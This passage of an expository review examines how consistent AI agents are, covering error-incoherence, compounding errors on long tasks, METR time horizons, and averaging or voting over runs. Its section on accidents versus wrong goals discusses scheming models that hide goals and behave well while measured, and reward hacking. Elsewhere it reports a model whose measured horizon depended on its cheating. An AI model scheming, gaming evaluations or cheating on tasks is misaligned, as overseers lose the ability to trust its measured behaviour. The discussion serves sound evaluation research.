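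The sorting may have contributed to the rise. It grouped together the questions that the largest model had the most trouble deciding, and that particular model's answers may have varied most on these questions. Reasoning lengths were correlated across model sizes, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The synthetic task gave a clearer trend. Hägele and colleagues trained small language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves downhill on a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points and recorded where it finished. Bias was the distance from the average finishing point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the scatter around that average. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the correct objective faster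 than they learned to keep up a long, coherent sequence of actions.

But the models ran at temperature 0, so the scatter came from the different starting points, not random sampling. A model that always stopped slightly short of the bottom, whichever side it came from, could have no bias but high variance. In lens model terms, that is a flaw in the rule. The experiment provides little evidence about whether larger models respond more consistently to identical inputs.

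### How the share can rise while answers become steadier

Error-incoherence describes the make-up of the error and not its size. It can rise while both parts shrink:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% |

The larger model's answers vary half as much as the smaller one's. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell even faster.

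On pass/fail tests, the link with accuracy has a simple form. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to its failure rate, 1 − p. Averaging over tasks, with a for accuracy and r for repeatability, gives

error-incoherence = a × (1 − r)

Error-incoherence is the chance that an agent that has just failed a task will pass it on the next try. If the agent's repeatability, r, stays at 0.60 while its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, error-incoherence rises from 8% to 32%. The same formula applies to SWE-bench, where each software test either passes or fails.

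The ShellBench results of Koc and colleagues show how misleading this could be. GPT-6 Astra was more repeatable than the group of models as a whole, but it was also more accurate, so its error-incoherence works out at 23%, compared with 19% for the group.

For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a version of the decomposition that averages the logarithms of the probabilities. When a model answers with a single letter, this version works almost like a majority vote, so once the right option is clearly the most common answer, practically all the remaining error counts as variance. For example, a model that chooses the right option in 40% of runs and the same wrong option in the other 60% has an error-incoherence of 67%. A better model with these shares reversed has an error-incoherence of 100%, although its answers vary exactly as much. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns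 with the Brier score, which would give 40% and 60% in this example.

So these findings about size do not show that larger models are less consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on reworded questions and found that the larger ones were more accurate and more stable. Reasoning before answering also improved both, though many answers still changed with the wording.

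### Evidence from later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on models released later in 2026, but several studies measured parts of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions were nearly all steady, which puts its error-incoherence there at roughly 5% or less.

Agents vary more on harder tasks, and some vary much more than others. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave agents tasks built from scientific software. In 28% of model-task pairs, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. Gemini's result changed on 33 of 85 tasks, Kimi's on 29 and Astra's on 8. These counts alone don't measure error-incoherence, because an agent that always fails also never changes its result.

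In *Memphis* (2026), a case study of agents in a simulated project, many failures were consistent. In each of three scenarios, the Sol agent made the same mistake in all three rounds. It wired parts too late in one scenario, gave up looking for lights in another and improvised unsuitable stands in the third. In an earlier simulator with different code, 14 of 16 Sol trials failed because of improvised stands. This is a small study of one project, but more runs would not have fixed these mistakes.

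In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why model size affects easy and hard questions differently. They gave three Qwen3.5 models logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables and usually ran each model 32 times on each size of puzzle. A score of 0 meant doing no better than random guessing, and 1 meant matching a strong conventional solver. A model's runs agreed when a puzzle was trivial or far too hard for it, and differed most when it scored about 0.5.

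If the same holds for other tasks, a larger model will vary less on problems that a smaller one could partly solve, but more on problems that the smaller one always failed. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since average scores close to 0 or 1 leave little room for variation. But the 4, 9 and 27 billion parameter models all followed a single curve, so size seemed to make little difference at a given level of success. Cai and colleagues expect variation to persist because people will give stronger models harder research problems.

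Other researchers have found that larger models repeat their mistakes more. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counted errors in which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that they stayed as common or became more common as models grew. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers to each question and looked at questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to agree with one another, especially in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

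This doesn't necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues, because the two measures use different answers. Shen and Yao leave out correct answers, and they also leave out questions that the model usually gets right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 9 runs of 20 and the same wrong answer in the other 11. By Shen and Yao's measure, its errors are as concentrated as possible, but its Brier error-incoherence is 45%. A larger model could therefore give fewer different wrong answers and still switch more often between wrong and right.

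Steady behaviour also doesn't show that an agent is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they took nearly the same steps in every run, and 41% to 65% of the time where their steps varied widely. But on the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 steady cases were scored as wrong. The researchers defined the hardest questions as those with low success rates, so many failures were inevitable. Some of the 52 were also probably scoring mistakes.

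### Accidents or wrong goals?

In a blog post on their results, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that is meant to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They exclude goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Suppose the lender wanted to predict default but trained its agent to match past officers' decisions. A more capable agent would copy the officers' prejudices more faithfully, and this bias would remain after the variance had gone. Hägele and colleagues therefore want more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended.

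*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes both the measure and the inference. It describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error is almost all variance, but that doesn't show that the model has no harmful goal. The post also notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions, and that small models in the synthetic task missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

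In the comments, the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. They revised the blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they defended the extrapolation, arguing that trends measured in small AI systems have often held in much larger ones. They also noted that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of their three settings, the survey and the synthetic task. Neither of these measured how a language model's answers vary between identical runs. The result for reasoning length supports their inference much more strongly.

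A harder problem is *scheming*, in which a model hides a wrong goal. The authors replied that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because they would consistently lead to the same unwanted outcome. The critic answered that a schemer would behave well while researchers were measuring it. I think the critic is right about these tests, because a model's errors on exam questions cannot rule out a goal that it conceals during the exam.

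We also can't infer much about an agent's persistence within a run from the variation between its runs. When Cai and colleagues ran an agent eight times on one programming problem, its final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, but within each run it mostly kept refining its early approach. An agent might likewise adopt a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it persistently, and its errors would then count largely as variance. David Johnston, who partly defended the paper in the comments, doubted that a capable agent would stay like this. An agent that loses track of its goal between runs, he reasoned, could also lose it from one day to the next. He argued that a highly skilled agent with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures are very weak evidence against that danger.

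*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, objects that scattered errors can have different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh conflicting values badly. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. If repeating the instruction fixes the error, the agent had lost track of it. The post predicts that losing track of instructions is the main cause in long tasks, but reports no experiments.

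## Long tasks in which the agent is given the plan

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact or made a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the slips by giving language models the knowledge and the plan the task required, then measuring only whether the models carried out each step.

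A lender could do the same by writing out its scoring formula, putting every applicant's figures in a table and asking the agent to look up the figures and do the sums. The agent wouldn't need to know anything about default. In lens model terms, the lender has supplied the rule, so the agent can lose accuracy only by departing from it, not by having learned a poor one.

### A running sum

Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

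All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models went clearly more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink as models got bigger.

This result counts against the claim that larger models know more but execute no better, because extra knowledge was of no use in the task. One weakness of the comparison is that the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a look-up but no real addition. A model that is perfect on that turn may still struggle to add 67 to −412. Sinha and colleagues also tested look-up and addition separately, and the models did much better on each alone, so poor arithmetic probably explains only part of the failure.

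The results followed the same trends at different temperatures, so random sampling was not the main cause of the slips. A model might make the same slip every time it received the same list of words, which would lower its linearity but leave its repeatability at 1.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

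steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half of the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the task length a model completes half of the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a large gain in ability on long tasks.

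It also means that short tests can miss large differences in execution. With 100 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time will often get the same score as one that is right 99.9% of the time. Some of the models that looked perfect on the first turn may have differed by this much.

However, a constant error rate doesn't fit the running-sum results. A model that completes 15 turns less than half of the time must average less than 95.5% accuracy per turn, which is well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn. Qwen3-32B's error rate must therefore have risen during the run.

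### Errors that lead to more errors

The rise could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the models, including the largest, became less accurate as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. People, by contrast, tend to improve with practice,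 as Karelaia and Hogarth found for both matching and consistency.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the text, so they reasoned from scratch on each turn. Deleting older turns also helped a model that did not reason, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

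Self-conditioning cannot explain why the runs failed, because the researchers counted a run as failed from its first mistake, before the model could see an error of its own. The effect matters more in tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake or earn partial credit. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household benchmark resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because they include agents that simply kept repeating an action that didn't work.

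### Reasoning before answering

In a second version of the task, a model received many words at once and had to give the final total in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), managed more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

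If errors were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result would imply one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5's one in about 9,800, so they would score 99.8% and 99.99% on a test of single steps. Longer reasoning was associated with more incoherent errors in the tests by Hägele and colleagues, but the models could hardly do this task without it. A majority vote over several short answers of the same total length helped only a little.

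A network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once instead of in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

These scores date from 2025, and nobody appears to have rerun the test on current models. The closest evidence comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 reached the ceiling on four. Astra was also much better than GPT-5.5 at tasks that require several steps in order, such as following a chain of look-ups. The 2025 models could not go beyond a few steps without written reasoning, but this was therefore not a fixed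 limit of language models.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

Most real tasks have no obvious number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. Its roughly 230 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, range from one second to more than 20 hours. Agents attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

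chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's *50% time horizon*, h, is the length at which the curve predicts success half of the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The chances of success multiply across minutes, as they do across steps when errors are independent, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half of the time should complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

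The model makes a prediction that is easy to check. Whatever the failure rate, the 50% horizon should be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or 3.1, times the 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizons, put the ratio at about 5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
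|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

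Every ratio is above 3.1. For a given 50% horizon, the agents do worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and better on long ones. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explained in February 2026. Ord puts the typical model at about 0.6, which implies a ratio of 6.6. The table shows the chance of success for three agents with the same 50% horizon:

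| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half of it | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The difference matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies less than 40 seconds. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

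### Does the failure rate really fall?

These curves compare success on short tasks with success on long ones, which are usually also harder, as Hamilton points out. None of them shows when an agent made its mistake. The error rate per step can appear to fall even if it never falls on any single task. Suppose half of the tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. The average starts at 2.55%. After 100 steps, nearly all the runs still free of errors are on the easier tasks, so the average is 0.13%.

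METR's data suggest that GPT-5's success on tasks near its 50% horizon depended more on which task it had than on luck during the run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were independent slips at the same rate on every task, only about 3% of the tasks would have the same result in all six runs. If the mixed tasks average one success in two, the repeatability, r, is about 0.67.

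The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many steps it has. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly increased as tasks went from 2 to 30 minutes of human time. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, one that completed 95% of 2-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

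Some of the gap between the two horizons may come from the curve fitting. The logistic curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which brings the ratio between them below 4.5. Errors in the estimated human times also make the curve too shallow. Ord was convinced because k was below 1 for every model, but the models all attempted the same tasks, so errors in the task lengths could have pushed every k in the same direction.

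### Do larger models become more reliable?

Hamilton found that more powerful models had lower failure rates throughout a task but did not have a lower k. METR likewise reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. From Claude Opus 4.5 to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.8, although both estimates are very uncertain. We would expect the 80% horizon to have grown more slowly if models were learning to solve longer tasks without becoming more dependable. But a horizon depends on knowledge, planning and execution, so we can't tell from these figures which of them improved.

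The time horizons of newer models are hard to measure. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment than on coding.

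The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based extrapolations with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A lender should therefore measure reliability on its own work before relying on a published horizon.

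### What recovery changes

Under the formula p^t, any mistake makes the whole task fail, but a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and fix the mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none would do equally well. A long time horizon can therefore come from careful execution, good recovery or both. Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at fixing their mistakes, though differences between tasks could produce the same pattern.

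An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and nothing in the running-sum task indicated that a total was wrong. When Sinha and colleagues told the models to recheck the previous total on every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of space for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself. A loan agent has a similar problem. It gets an error message if a calculation crashes, but if it misreads a debt, the resulting rating looks ordinary, and the lender may not learn of a default for years.

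An agent may also have to undo the consequences of a mistake. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an early error can spread through both the text an agent is working from and the files it has changed. Their system saves matching copies of both, so the agent can return to an earlier point and use information from its previous attempts to try again. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. Agents can also fail because they lose track of what the task requires and what they have already done. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) addresses this by keeping a record of both and having each change to it audited independently.

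An agent that recovers from its errors can handle far longer tasks than its step accuracy alone would allow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that kept going through a million-step task by dividing it into parts, checking each part for errors and taking votes. To complete a million independent steps half the time, an agent can leave no more than about 0.7 lasting errors per million steps. If it slipped on 1% of its steps, it would have to repair all but about 7 in every 100,000 slips.

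## Ways to make an agent more consistent without teaching it more

Checks and votes kept the million-step system running without adding to its model's knowledge. A lender can use similar methods on a single judgment. The simplest is to run the loan agent several times on each application and average the ratings.

### Averaging several runs

The random part of a rating, e, differs from run to run, so averaging k independent runs reduces its variance from Var(e) to Var(e)/k. The variance of M, the agent's long-run average rating, stays the same. Putting the smaller variance into the definition of repeatability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

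r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the repeatability of one run and r_k is the repeatability of the average. The agent in the worked example has a linearity of 0.95, a repeatability of 0.71 and an achievement of 0.576. Achievement grows with the square root of repeatability:

| Runs averaged | Repeatability | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
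| 5 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.68 |

Five runs give the lender three quarters of the possible gain. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found a similar pattern in safety scores, whose stability improved most steeply between one run and five.

Achievement stops at 0.68 because averaging removes only e. It doesn't change steady errors, so G stays the same. Averaging five runs would raise the achievement of the lender's erratic agent from 0.57 to 0.73 but leave the steady agent's at 0.57.

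Some agents have little random variation to remove. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each graded 996 short answers three times. The reliability of a single run was between 0.94 and 0.98, so averaging three runs would raise achievement by about 2% at most.

An agent's answers can also agree closely across runs of one prompt but vary when the lender changes the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings. Reliability was 0.93 across runs of one model with one prompt, but 0.74 when differences between prompts and between models counted as error. Extra runs helped little, while spreading the same number of calls over several prompts and models helped most. A lender that can make only five runs might therefore use five wordings of its instructions once each.

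Combining different models is riskier, because the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all the raters are equally good. AlMarri et al. (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, combined a conventional model trained on past loans with a language model that had no such training. The conventional model ranked a random good loan above a random bad one 73% of the time, the language model 67%, and the combination 70%, so the lender would have done better with the conventional model alone.

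### Averaging ratings from small and large models

If larger models are less noisy, averaging should help them less. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". People are more willing to accept such a statement if the property is common in the group or sets the group apart. The more distinctive the property, the less its frequency matters, so people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do.

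Twelve models rated how acceptable each statement was, how common the property was and how distinctive it was. The researchers then tested whether acceptability depended on the other two ratings in the human way. They did this once with each model's own ratings of the two cues and once with ratings averaged over a group of similar models. On 582 naturally occurring statements, averaging strengthened the human pattern in five of the six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and made it statistically significant in three. Four of the six larger models hardly changed. The other two are bigger versions of models in the small group, which allows a direct comparison. More negative numbers mean a stronger human pattern:

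| Model | With its own cue ratings | With averaged cue ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | −0.14 | −0.18 |

Abassy and colleagues infer that the small models may already have followed the human rule, but that their ratings of the cues were too noisy to reveal it. On this reading, the larger models' ratings were already much less noisy. The evidence is indirect because the researchers averaged across different models rather than repeated runs of one, which also cancelled each model's lasting quirks. They averaged six small models, but only four in one of the larger groups and two in the other, and having fewer models would by itself make averaging less effective. Repeated runs of each model would give a clearer answer.

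### Majority votes

The lender can't average answers such as "approve" and "reject", but it can take a majority vote across several runs. Suppose an agent is right about an applicant in 60% of its runs. A majority vote of five runs is then right 68% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 75% of the time. If the agent is right in only 40% of its runs, the same votes are right 32% and 25% of the time. Voting makes the agent more consistent in both cases, but in the second it also makes the wrong answer more frequent.

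When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are all different. It also cites an early success where voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM model on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting does worse when the wrong answers agree. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from two small models on each of 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting removed only an occasional lucky success on most questions and greatly improved accuracy on a few.

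On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 29% of the time, so agreement did not show which votes to trust. These are weak, older models, and a stronger model's most common answer would be right more often.

Reasoning before answering both hurts and helps voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the larger model on one maths test, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning reduced the share of problems that the models got right less than half of the time, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On that maths test, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Giving more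 weight to confident answers was no better than a plain vote.

A vote among different models corrects errors only if the models make different ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

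A lender also has to decide how many votes to take. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, it took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. This measures how stable the verdict was, not whether it was right. The answers were of similar quality and appeared in random order, and at least one of the models tended to prefer whichever came first. Some of the apparent randomness was therefore a consistent response to order. Asking once in each order would cancel that effect with fewer votes.

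### Replacing the agent with a rule

An agent can be bootstrapped in the same way as a human expert, by fitting a linear model to its ratings and using the model's predictions in their place. In the worked example, this raises achievement to 0.72 if C is zero, compared with 0.68 from averaging unlimited runs.

If the agent's departures from a linear rule contain valid knowledge, however, the model discards it and the average keeps it. With unlimited runs, the agent's achievement is

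(0.576 + 0.36 × C) / √0.71

This exceeds 0.72 when C is above about 0.08. An average of five runs beats the model when C is above about 0.15, but a single run does so only when C is above 0.40. Human judges who found their own cues had a mean C of 0.13, so a lender whose agent searches for its own evidence should compare the model with an average of several runs before switching to it.

Instead of fitting a rule, the lender could ask the agent to write one down as a scoring sheet or a program. However, the agent may not follow the rule it writes. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models stated that they would always refuse requests for advice on poisoning animals, but their scores for following this rule ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. The lender should therefore test the written rule as it would test a new judge.

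Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, allow a fairly direct comparison. They had GPT-5.5 choose the better of two answers, and also had it turn general criteria, such as the clarity of an argument, into programs that made the same choice. GPT-5.5 wrote three versions for each test, and the table gives the best:

| What the answers were about | GPT-5.5 judging directly | Best program by GPT-5.5 |
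|---|---|---|
| Health | 64% | 53% |
| Quality of arguments | 90% | 82% |
| General helpfulness | 79% | 74% |

The programs were perfectly repeatable but less accurate on all three tests. On health questions they were barely better than chance. One program written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91% on arguments, but it was the best of nine on that test, so its score may partly reflect luck.

Programs did better when a model wrote new ones for each question. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, studied judges that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for every query, and the researchers averaged their grades and rounded down. They compared the result with the grades of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the documents itself. The table shows agreement with human assessors, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what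 chance would give:

| Test collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 graded examples | Sonnet 5.5, 16 graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
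| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| COVID-19 research | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without examples, the programs did about as well as Sonnet on the first four sets of short passages and worse on the longer documents. With 16 graded examples per query, they beat Sonnet on those four sets, but the examples added knowledge about the task, so consistency alone cannot explain the gain. The programs also had the advantage of being written by a stronger model.

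Ordinary bootstrapping failed here. Agichtein and colleagues fitted one regression to Sonnet's grades, using general features of the text, and the regression's agreement with the assessors was 0.20 to 0.47 lower than that of the programs. A single formula for all queries can't represent that a good passage on the founding of the Salvation Army should mention 1865. Loan applications suit a single formula better, because income, debt and missed payments matter for every applicant.

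The programs also lost valid knowledge. For a query about cold bridging, one passage explained that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation. Sonnet gave it the same grade as the human assessor did, but the programs searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" and graded it irrelevant. In the 2019 and 2020 collections, the programs without examples gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that the assessors had given the highest grade.

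### Trained substitutes

A lender can also train a small model on the agent's ratings. This model is more flexible than a regression with three weights, so it may also learn some of the random variation. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that training one language model on the average of several responses from another passed on less noise than training it on single responses.

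The broadest recent comparison covers *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 of them with four language model judges. Subramanian did not train them to copy those judges, so this is not bootstrapping, but it shows how well a fast substitute can do. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the decision models and all four judges:

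| Judge | Choosing the correct answer of two | Choosing the answer that follows instructions | Choosing the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 83.7 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 66.6 | 71.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
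| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |

The two best decision models beat Haiku and matched GPT-5.6 run without reasoning, but they clearly lost to the reasoning judges at checking whether an answer was correct. Most of that gap closed when GPT-5.6 supplied the knowledge by writing one reference answer per question for the decision models to compare with. Eleven of the 14 decision models then scored between 90% and 93%. Picking the best of 16 answers with one such reference and 16 calls to the decision model Jev cost about a sixteenth as much as using GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

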